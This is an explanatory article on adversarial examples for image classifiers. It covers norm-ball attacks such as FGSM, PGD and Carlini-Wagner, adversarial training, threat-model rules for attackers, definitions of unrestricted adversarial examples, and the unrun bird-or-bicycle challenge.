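# Adversarial examples beyond norm balls: testing image classifiers with semantic, disguised and flow-based changes

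## Adversarial examples and the norm-ball test

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, someone changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a viewer to notice, and an image classifier, a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, assigns the wrong label with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described this effect in 2013. Most research since then has allowed the attacker only small changes to pixel values, measured by a mathematical norm. The images within the allowed distance of the original form a norm ball, and a norm-ball test searches the ball for images that the classifier gets wrong.

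Real attackers can also warp or recolour a picture, photograph the object from an odd angle or put a sticker on it, and these changes need not stay inside a norm ball. But the methods for finding such images mostly developed from norm-ball research and reuse its techniques.

### Pixels, logits and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale picture of $h$ by $w$ pixels is a vector $x$ with $hw$ entries, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour picture has three entries per pixel, for red, green and blue. CIFAR-10, the usual benchmark in this field, is a collection of colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, so it is a vector of 3,072 numbers.

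A neural network computes one score per class from this vector, called a logit and written $Z(x)_i$ for class $i$. The class with the largest logit becomes the label. The softmax function, $p_i = e^{Z_i} / \sum_j e^{Z_j}$, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people usually read as probabilities. The loss measures how badly the network does on one image. A common choice is the cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. It is near zero when $p_y$ is near 1 and grows as $p_y$ falls.

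During training, backpropagation computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the network's parameters $\theta$, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and uses backpropagation to compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. The result is the input gradient $\nabla_x L$, a vector with one entry for each pixel value. A positive entry means that slightly raising that pixel value raises the loss. Computing the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

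### Norms and the budget

Write the change to the image as $\delta = x' - x$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three norms that most attacks use to measure it:

- $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ at all, however much they differ.
- $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

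The tester picks one norm and a budget $\varepsilon$, and the attacker may submit any valid image with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10 the usual choice is $L_\infty$ with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change every value at once by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range.

The norms permit quite different changes. Turning one grey-scale pixel from black to white is the smallest possible change in $L_0$ and the largest possible in $L_\infty$. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 exactly reaches the $L_\infty$ limit, but the change has an $L_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 that testers usually allow under $L_2$.

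### One step along the sign of the gradient

Which of the allowed changes does the most damage? Take the margin $m(x) = Z(x)_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z(x)_i$, the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival. The classifier errs once $m$ drops below zero. For a small change the margin is roughly linear in the pixels:

$$m(x + \delta) \approx m(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x m(x).$$

Under an $L_\infty$ budget, each $\delta_i$ can vary independently between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so the attacker can minimise the sum term by term. The lowest value of $g_i \delta_i$ is $-\varepsilon |g_i|$, reached at $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. Adding up the terms gives a total drop of $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, which is the budget times the $L_1$ norm of the gradient.

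Suppose the margin is 2 and the absolute entries of the gradient sum to 100. At $\varepsilon = 8/255 \approx 0.0314$ the drop is about 3.1, so the margin falls to about $-1.1$ and the label changes. With only two classes, the probability of the correct one would fall from 88% to 24%. At 4/255 the drop would be about 1.6 and the label would stay the same. The real drop is often slightly smaller than the calculated one, even where the network is close to linear, because a pixel that is already black cannot get darker.

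Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If the gradient of 100 is spread evenly over 3,072 entries and each pixel value moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the effects mostly cancel, and the margin typically moves by about 0.06. The attack is stronger because its thousands of tiny changes all move the margin in the same direction.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave this argument and drew the attack from it. They wrote it with the loss, which the attacker wants to raise:

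$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

With two classes, this is the same step as the one above. With more, the cross-entropy mixes in all the wrong classes, not just the nearest, so some signs can differ. On a logistic regression model, where the linear formula finds the true worst case, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error in telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. That is a large change per pixel, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and people still read them easily. They argued more broadly that adversarial examples come from models being too linear in a space with very many dimensions, since the drop grows with the number of pixels while the largest change to any one pixel stays the same. This assumes that the average gradient entry keeps its size as images get larger.

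### Repeated steps and projection

Deep networks are only roughly linear, and a gradient taken at the original image can be a poor guide by the time the attacker reaches the edge of the ball. The standard remedy is projected gradient descent (PGD): take a small step, return to the allowed set if the step has left it, recompute the gradient and go again. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack, in the form

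$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces a point with the nearest allowed one. For an $L_\infty$ ball, the projection clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original, then to the range from 0 to 1. The search starts at a random point in the ball, and careful testers repeat it from several random points.

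Measured robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly after an attack, depends heavily on how hard the attack searches. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network, always with a budget of 8/255. It classified 56.1% of the test images correctly after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Only the search differed, so a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is decent evidence, but as they noted, it cannot rule out isolated points with a much higher loss that gradient steps rarely reach.

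### The penalty formulation

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the worst image inside it. One can also ask for the smallest change that produces an error. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, call the two families fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. The classic example of the minimum-norm kind is the one by Carlini and Wagner, who replaced the hard requirement "the label must change" with a penalty:

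$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big).$$

The attacker's target class is $t$. While another class has a larger logit, $f$ is positive, and minimising it moves the image towards $t$. Once $t$ leads by $\kappa$, $f$ stops decreasing, and the search only has to minimise the size of the change. A narrow lead is enough when $\kappa = 0$, while a larger $\kappa$ requires the classifier to make the error with more confidence.

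If the constant $c$ is too small, the optimiser stays close to the original image and the label never changes. If it is too large, distance has no influence on the first steps, which cross the boundary and end up further from the original than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for the smallest $c$ that works, using twenty rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each. To keep pixel values valid, they wrote each one as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimised over $w$.

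They compared seven choices of $f$. The worst, cross-entropy, was then the most common suggestion, and it produced distances three times as large as the best. Its gradient is tiny near a confidently classified image and grows enormously towards the decision boundary, so no single $c$ works along the whole path, whereas differences of logits change at a fairly steady rate. The choice mattered in practice against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Distillation had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded on every image.

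### Goals and access

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the class $t$ that the classifier should output. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it is easier. PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack can each be targeted or untargeted. Targeted PGD lowers the loss for $t$, while untargeted PGD raises the loss for the correct class $y$. The untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack penalises the margin of the correct class.

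Everything so far has also assumed white-box access, in which the attacker knows the network's parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit images and look at the outputs. Such an attacker can still try transfer, which means building adversarial examples against their own network and hoping that they fool the target too. They often do, but the attack can be much weaker. The network that Mądry and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 87.3% on unaltered images and, as above, 50.0% under seven steps of white-box PGD. Its accuracy was 64.2% on examples made against an independently trained copy, and 86.0% on examples made against a copy given only ordinary training, just 1.3 points below its accuracy on unaltered images. A robust accuracy therefore means little unless the attacker's access is reported with it, and access and goal are only two of the rules that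 a tester has to fix.

### Adversarial training

The same search can improve the classifier. In adversarial training, the training algorithm attacks each batch of images as it goes and fits the network to the altered versions under their original labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

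The inner maximum is the attack, over a set $S$ of allowed changes. The outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already made adversarial training computationally practical with their one-step attack. On handwritten digits, training on images from that attack reduced a network's error under it from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%, as the cancelling in the example above would suggest. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger perturbation budgets, a network trained this way learns to cope only with the narrow range of images that the one-step attack produces and has no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD images worked much better and produced the network in the figures above.

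Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. With standard training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on these images, about eight points more. That gap seems typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared published CIFAR-10 models trained against the 8/255 attack with standard models of the same or a similar architecture and found the adversarially trained models 7.6 points less accurate on average.

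### Why norm balls, and where they fail

Goodfellow and colleagues justified the $L_\infty$ ball on principle. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes below that size. The usual budget is now eight times larger, and researchers keep the ball for more practical reasons. It specifies exactly which changes a defence has to withstand, and projecting onto it takes one line of code. Using the same $\varepsilon$ also makes results from different papers comparable, provided the attack code is sound. Cinà and colleagues found that one well-known attack scored 90.9% of the best achievable strength in one software library and 26% in another.

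In 2025 and 2026, the test usually means running AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks used by the public leaderboard *RobustBench*, at a single budget. That budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, as in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), or 4/255 on the larger photographs of ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% without it. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue for reporting results over a range of budgets instead, because the ranking of models changes with $\varepsilon$.

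A norm still does not measure what people see. Carlini and Wagner said that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and Mądry and colleagues listed better notions of similarity as future work. Suppose an image of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, with the pattern continuing at the edge. The shift swaps black and white at every pixel. The $L_\infty$ distance between the two images is 1, about 32 times the usual budget, and the $L_0$ and $L_2$ distances are also the largest possible for images of that size. Yet anyone shown the two images separately would take them for the same one.

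Increasing the budget enough to include the shifted stripes does not help, because the ball then includes every other image too. A blank mid-grey picture is at an $L_\infty$ distance of only 0.5 from the original, so by this measure it is more similar to the original than the shifted stripes are.

Stripes are an extreme case. In a photograph, a one-pixel shift barely alters a clear sky and changes pixel values mostly along edges. The picture looks the same, but the $L_2$ distance is still large, as *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) points out. A classifier that made no errors inside the ball could therefore still fail on the shifted picture. Conversely, noise on a smooth surface can be plainly visible while staying inside the ball, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) notes. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via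 Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 images within 8/255 no longer fit their original label.

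## Deciding which inputs count as adversarial

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cat. Replacing it with a photograph of a dog changes the output to "dog", but this is not an attack, because the new label is correct. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that researchers adopted norm balls to exclude such cases, using a small distance from the original as a proxy for "still looks like the same thing". A tester who drops the norm ball needs another rule for which changes count as valid attacks, and needs it before the search begins. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the full set of rules a threat model, which covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. They point out that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

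The term "adversarial example" has no accepted definition, as Goodfellow noted in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). Goodfellow coined it while helping to write Szegedy's paper, which used it for imperceptible changes, but later preferred a much broader meaning: any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Under this meaning, a phone snapshot of an apple in a mesh bag counts, because Goodfellow looked for a strange setting that would fool a vision model (it tagged the picture only as "material"). A failed attempt also counts, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%. Usage still varies, and *SDM* (2026) includes the norm ball in its definition.

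### Five rules for the attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, treat a robustness test as a game and ask which rules a real attacker would have to obey. They focus mainly on the action space, the set of inputs the attacker may submit, and describe five such spaces.

Two of them hand the attacker a starting image, drawn at random from the data:

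- Indistinguishable perturbation: a person must be unable to detect any change from the original.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the change can be as visible as the attacker likes, provided the content survives. A picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person.

In the other three, the attacker chooses or makes the image:

- Non-suspicious input: it must look to a person like a real input.
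- Content-constrained input: it must carry some payload. It might have to show a cat, but any cat will do.
- Unconstrained input: anything at all.

Gilmer and colleagues illustrate content preservation with a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid, while an automated system looks for copies and shuts them down. The pirate cannot substitute a different match, so the starting video is fixed. The viewers are all on the pirate's side and will tolerate cropping, a wide border or a camera pointed at a television screen, all tricks that pirates already use. Content preservation also applies to someone who wants to get compromising pictures of a victim past a social media filter. The victim has to stay recognisable but, unlike the pirate's audience, the viewers are neutral third parties.

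In the non-suspicious case, a group of people whose faces are on a banned list want to get any one of them past a set of cameras. Guards do not know the banned faces, but they make sure that everyone's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. The attacker may use any physical disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. Measuring how far the disguise departs from the attacker's own face makes little sense, since the guards never see that face. Without guards, the attack becomes unconstrained.

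Spam is a familiar example of a content-constrained attack. The spammer can build the whole picture from scratch, but the recipient has to be able to read the advertisement. A spammer who has to deliver one particular message is closer to the pirate. With malware, nobody looks at the input, but the program must still run. Under the unconstrained rule, for example, a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold anything up to the camera.

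They found no convincing example of an attacker who is limited to indistinguishable perturbations. Many attackers would benefit from a subtler change, which is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But an attacker who fails with a subtle change can try a more obvious one or a different starting image.

### The case against norm balls as a security test

This is awkward for norm-ball research, because its tests most closely resemble the indistinguishable rule. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it by at most $\varepsilon$. Many of these papers presented their defences as security work, so Gilmer and colleagues examined the threats the papers cited and asked whether an attacker would bother with tiny pixel changes.

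Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which works every time and needs no knowledge of machine learning. A driver dodging traffic cameras can coat the number plate with a spray that overexposes photographs, which also defeats human reviewers. A fraudster who tricks a cash machine into misreading a cheque leaves an image that does not match the transaction, so the bank will reverse the payment sooner. In each case the attacker has an easier option that a norm-ball defence does not prevent.

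They also proposed the test set attack, a check that any tester can apply. The attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. For Mądry and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 networks, an attacker choosing images at random would need about 8 tries on average to find an error in the adversarially trained network and about 21 in the other.

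To show how little norm-ball robustness might carry over to other kinds of change, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the strongest defence then known on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues had trained it to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and nobody had broken it within that limit. The new attack changed only the background, defined as every pixel more than two steps from a bright one. Accuracy fell to 0%, although people could still read the digits. A simpler attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It used no knowledge of the network, and the median number of tries before an error was six.

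The replies mostly concede that the norm ball is a poor model of real attackers and defend it on other grounds. One reply came from Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, who dissented in a separate subsection from its argument about the test set attack. He argued that security depends on how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and reuse it against other models, and that a standard test set doesn't measure any of this. The right trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness therefore depends on how often attackers turn up. In one comparison on ImageNet, a defended model with lower ordinary accuracy was the better choice only if at least 7.1% of its inputs were adversarial. That figure is uncertain, because a stronger attack could lower the defended model's score.

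In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow calls the norm ball a toy game that should not primarily be about human perception. Its purpose is to supply labels, because asking people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive, while an image close enough to a labelled one can be given the same label. On this view, $\varepsilon$ should be as large as possible without changing the class, whether or not anyone can see the change. The need to preserve labels also explains the preference for $L_\infty$. Excluding 1s, the closest two MNIST images of different digits in $L_2$ are a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a 4 looking like a 4 but moves it by 4.8 in $L_2$. An $L_2$ ball large enough to include the noisy image would therefore also include other digits. In $L_\infty$, the noise moves the image by only 0.3, while the closest different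 digits are 0.76 apart.

Carlini and colleagues add two more reasons that don't involve attackers. First, small perturbations reveal a gap between people and machines that ordinary accuracy does not measure. Second, an adversarial search can find failures too rare for random testing to find reliably. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching it.

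They call the norm-ball threat model "highly limited", but argue that a classifier that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic rules too. This argument is convincing for the pirate, who is allowed to make any small pixel change, but less convincing for someone in a disguise, who cannot set pixel values one by one. Rando and colleagues similarly describe robustness in the ball as necessary but not sufficient, and add that even this limited problem remains largely unsolved.

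Only one reply, *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018), offers the missing example. It studies ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. An ad network has to show the advertisement its client paid for, so it cannot keep trying others until one gets through. It also does not want to spoil the picture for the user, and it can download the ad-blocker and study it offline, which gives it white-box access. This fits the norm-ball game better than any of the earlier scenarios, but web users never see the original advertisement next to the altered one, so the change is easier to hide than it would be in a side-by-side comparison.

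The criticism held in other settings, and a survey from the same year, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), agreed that very few papers claiming security consequences described a concrete and practical threat. But the alternative rules are hard to define. A blog post, foldl.me's *Motivating the rules of the game for adversarial example research*, points out that an exact definition of "content-preserving" requires knowing which images people treat as equivalent for the task, and that working this out may be as hard as building a perfect classifier. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty, noting that some of the best automatic measures of image similarity are themselves neural networks, like the classifiers being tested.

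### Three formal definitions

Researchers have tried to make the rule exact in three main ways. The closest to the norm ball is a perturbation set. For each image $x$, the tester specifies a set $S(x)$ of altered versions that should keep its label, and the attacker looks for the one with the highest loss. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, write it as a transformation with a budget:

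$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The function $g$ alters the image and $z$ controls how. If $g(z,x) = x + z$, the allowed images form the ordinary norm ball. If $g$ rotates the picture by $z$ degrees and $\varepsilon = 30$, the attacker may rotate it by up to 30 degrees in either direction, no matter how much the pixel values change. For changes that nobody can write as a formula, such as new lighting in a room, Wong and Kolter train a neural network as $g$ on pairs of pictures of the same scene before and after the change.

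Such a set might miss the real changes it is supposed to represent. Wong and Kolter therefore take a real pair, $x$ and its altered version $\tilde{x}$, and look for the $z$ within the budget that brings $g(z,x)$ closest to $\tilde{x}$. If the remaining distance is below a chosen tolerance, the set covers that change. A set containing every possible image would also pass this check, so someone still has to confirm that the images in $S(x)$ keep their labels.

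Definitions of an unrestricted adversarial example put people into the rule itself. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, collected four conditions from earlier benchmarks and contests:

1. The attacker made the image by modifying another one, in a way that no pixel norm limits.
2. People give both images the same label.
3. The classifier labelled the original correctly and gets the modified version wrong.
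4. Someone who sees the modified image on its own does not take it for a modified image.

Their formal version assumes that the original $x$ has exactly one correct label. Write $h(x)$ for the label that people most often give to $x$, and $r(x)$ for their rating of how modified it looks. The altered image $x'$ then has to satisfy

$$h(x') = h(x), \qquad f(x') \ne h(x'),$$

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[r(x')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x)]\,\big| \le \Delta.$$

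The assumptions about the original image close two loopholes. Without them, an attacker could claim success by leaving an already misclassified image unchanged, as in the test set attack, or by moving the classifier from one correct label to another. The last condition compares altered images with unaltered ones from the same source, so an attack on old, grainy photographs only has to produce images that look as natural as other photographs of that kind. Fazlija and colleagues used $\Delta = 0.2$ in their study, and images from all six published attacks they tested failed to look unmodified. Because the condition compares averages over images, one clumsy edit could still pass if most of the others were good.

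Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, drop the starting image altogether. Let $O$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ the label that people give and $f(x)$ the label from the classifier. The adversarial examples are

$$A_u = \{\, x \in O : o(x) \ne f(x) \,\}.$$

Their motivating case is an attacker who makes a new stop sign, perhaps in another font or size, that people still recognise but a classifier does not. *VENOM* (2025) uses the same definition, which is so broad that an ordinary test photograph the classifier gets wrong belongs to $A_u$, even if nobody intended harm. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) more narrowly requires even unrestricted examples to stay faithful to the meaning of the original image.

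### One photograph under different rules

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a sparrow on a grey wall as "bird". An attacker then uses an image editor to draw a thick, flat green line across the wall without touching the sparrow, and the classifier's output changes to "bicycle".

| Rule | Valid attack? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ ball, 8/255 | No | The line changes pixel values by far more than eight levels |
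| Indistinguishable | No | Anyone comparing the two pictures sees the line |
| Content-preserving | Yes | It is still the same sparrow |
| Non-suspicious | No | Someone has obviously drawn on the picture |
| Content-constrained, payload "a bird" | Yes | The picture shows a bird |
| Unconstrained | Yes | Anything goes |
| $S(x)$: rotations up to 30 degrees | No | Rotation cannot produce the line |
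| $S(x)$: one line drawn on the background | Yes | The line is a permitted change |
| Fazlija and colleagues | No | People would rate the picture as modified |
| Song and colleagues | Unclear | See below |

Song and colleagues' definition requires the image to look realistic, which seems to exclude the line. In their experiments, however, five online workers each chose a label for the image or clicked a button to say that it was not legitimate or fitted no class, and the majority vote decided. Most workers would probably click "bird", so the attack would count. A tester should therefore check what the workers were asked as well as the definition in the paper.

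The classifier's error is real whichever rule applies, but the rule determines which claim the error refutes. Carlini and colleagues say that if a defence is claimed to be robust only within an $L_2$ distance of 1.5, an example outside that limit may be an important finding but does not break the defence. The green line does not disprove a classifier's norm-ball guarantee, though it shows that the classifier has limited use against pirates and spammers.

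### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In September 2018 a group mostly from Google proposed a contest with no required starting image, norm limit or list of permitted changes. Brown and Olsson (2018) announced it in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, and Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) set out the rules in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Defenders would submit classifiers that tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, whether a photograph, a composite, a 3D rendering or the output of a generative model. A defence would fail if it confidently misclassified even one of these pictures.

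The organisers deliberately made the task easy for defenders. A classifier could answer "bird", "bicycle" or abstain, and could abstain on every picture that an attacker sent. To stop it from abstaining on everything, the organisers also required it to handle a private set of ordinary pictures. Brown and colleagues describe this 80% rule in three ways: reach 80% accuracy on the set, abstain on no more than 20% of it, or get perfect accuracy on 80% of it. The strictest reading is the best one to reuse. It requires the classifier to answer at least 80% of the pictures and get every one of those right. Under the first two wordings, a model that never abstains and misclassifies 15% of ordinary pictures could enter.

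At least three paid human judges would look at each picture to decide whether the attack was valid. All of them had to be sure that it contained one of the two objects and not the other, meaning that each judge was confident no other judge would disagree. The object had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off. Toys, drawings and sculptures did not count, but photorealistic renderings did. The rules also excluded random noise and pictures of a bird riding a bicycle. The sparrow with the green line would qualify if the bird was large enough. Fazlija and colleagues cite this contest as a source for their four conditions, but its rules are looser because an attacker needed no original image and did not have to hide the editing.

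Attackers would have full access to each defence, including its code and trained parameters. The organisers would publish the week's attacks after each Friday deadline, and defenders could appeal against pictures that seemed ambiguous. A new defence could enter only if it withstood every attack submitted so far. The organisers or the defenders could then "stake" it by offering a small prize to whoever broke it first. The first staked defence to survive 90 days would win half the total prize pool, once a review board had rechecked every picture that the judges had rejected. Surviving 90 days would not prove that a defence could withstand attacks nobody had tried, but the prizes gave people a reason to try them.

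The challenge began with a warm-up using attacks that everyone knew in advance. The first attack tried rotations and shifts from a grid. The second, SPSA, searched an $L_\infty$ ball by estimating gradients from the classifier's outputs. The third, the Boundary attack, looked for small $L_2$ changes by moving along the boundary where the label changes. The scoreboard in the project's repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, also covered common image corruptions. It lists percentage accuracy at 80% coverage, meaning the model may skip a fifth of the images. The two ResNets, a standard type of image network, were the organisers' baselines.

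| Entry | Date | Unaltered | Corruptions | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (Qin and Uesato) | Dec 2019 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TRADESv2 (Zhang and Li) | Jan 2019 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 95.0 |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | Sept 2018 | 100 | 99.2 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| ResNet trained on birds and bicycles | Oct 2018 | 98.8 | 74.6 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |

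A perfect row of warm-up scores might mean little, as Brown and colleagues had already explained. They built a worthless defence that added a little random noise to each picture and rounded the output to 0 or 1. The noise kept moving the boundary that the Boundary attack tries to follow, and the rounding hid the gradient from SPSA. Both attacks failed, although the underlying classifier was no better. Nothing suggests that Qin and Uesato's entry relied on such a trick, but its score shows only that it withstood a few known attacks. The contest was meant to test defences against attackers who could invent new ones.

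That contest appears never to have run. It was due to start once somebody had conclusively beaten the warm-up. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying the December entry and preparing to launch, according to a copy of their status note kept by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. By then the repository belonged to the funder Open Philanthropy. Its code last changed on 17 September 2020, and that was still the latest change shown in *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025. There is no record of a staked defence, an open-phase attack or a prize.

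An unrestricted contest with tighter rules did take place in 2021, on ImageNet. According to *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), the organisers supplied 15 starting images for each of 1,000 classes, all of which the target models classified correctly. In the final stage, contestants submitted their attack programs, the organisers ran them on 5,000 unseen images, and people scored the images that fooled the models. According to *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), the judges gave an image zero for meaning if its content had changed and one if it had not, and rated its visual quality from 1 to 5. In practice, this was the content-preserving rule with extra credit for visual quality. The entry described in that paper beat the runner-up by 4.59% on the final score and by 23.91% on average image quality.

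## Running the search, and knowing when it has failed

Once the rules for which images an attacker may submit are set, someone still has to find one that the classifier gets wrong. An unsuccessful search can mean that no such image exists or that the search was too weak, and Scionis and colleagues point out that a high robust accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. Researchers have years of practice at catching weak searches over pixel changes, but less with rotated, warped or recoloured images, where methods that work well on pixels can fail badly.

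### Following the gradient through a transformation

PGD changes each pixel value separately. To search over another kind of change, the tester writes the altered image as

$$x' = A(x, \delta),$$

where $A$ is a transformation, like the $g$ in Wong and Kolter's perturbation sets, and $\delta$ now stands for its settings, not for a pixel-by-pixel difference. A colour change, for example, might have three settings, one per channel.

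If $A$ is differentiable, the chain rule gives the effect of each setting on the loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_k} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i} \, \frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial \delta_k}.$$

The first factor is the input gradient, taken at the altered image. The second is the rate at which setting $k$ changes pixel value $i$. Backpropagation computes the sum in one backward pass, because $A$ acts as an extra layer in front of the network. The attacker takes a small step in $\delta$, moves any setting that has left its range back to the nearest limit, applies $A$ to the original image again and repeats. Returning to the original each time prevents rotations and warps from blurring the image a little more at every step.

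An image has no values between its pixels, so software shifts it sideways by a fraction of a pixel by blending neighbouring values. When the content moves left by a fraction $a$ of a pixel, each new value is $x'_i = (1-a)\,x_i + a\,x_{i+1}$, and its derivative with respect to $a$ is $x_{i+1} - x_i$. This difference is close to zero in a clear sky and large at the edge of a roof. If a pixel has the value 0.2 and its right-hand neighbour 0.8, a shift of a tenth of a pixel raises the value by 0.06. The gradient for the shift is the sum of these differences over the whole picture, each weighted by the input gradient. Because the differences compare only adjacent pixels, the gradient does not show what a three-pixel shift would bring in.

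The settings can also have different units, such as pixels and degrees, so each needs a step size in proportion to its range. Some changes have no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression, which rounds numbers, or a choice among ten stickers. The tester then needs a smooth stand-in for $A$ or a search that doesn't use gradients.

### Penalty or budget

Both formulations from norm-ball research carry over. If $s(\delta)$ measures the size of the change, the attacker can solve either

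$$\min_\delta \; s(\delta) + c \cdot f(A(x,\delta)) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{s(\delta) \le \varepsilon} \; L(A(x,\delta), y).$$

The budget on the right keeps every image the search produces within the size limit. It doesn't favour smaller changes within that limit, so the search may return a rotation of 30 degrees where 4 would have been enough. The penalty on the left favours small changes but sets no limit. One picture may need 3 degrees and the next 50, and the tester learns the size only after the search.

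A penalty is also harder to tune. Both searches need a step size and a number of steps, but the penalty also needs a value of $c$, and the best value differs from image to image. Carlini and Wagner's binary search repeated the whole optimisation for every value it tried. Using one $c$ for all images takes less computation, but the success rate then depends on the value chosen. A larger $c$ gives more errors and bigger changes, so a success rate of 95% means little unless the sizes of the changes are reported too.

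The simplest way to compare classifiers fairly is to give them all the same hard budget. Penalty results also work if the tester records $d(x)$, the size of the smallest successful change found for each image. The robust accuracy at any budget $\varepsilon$ is then the share of images with $d(x) > \varepsilon$, counting $d(x)$ as zero where the classifier got the unchanged image wrong. One set of runs gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each budget. The search may miss smaller successful changes, so the curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Rankings can change with the budget. When Scionis and colleagues moved the $L_2$ budget away from the leaderboard's usual value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences rose or fell by at least five places.

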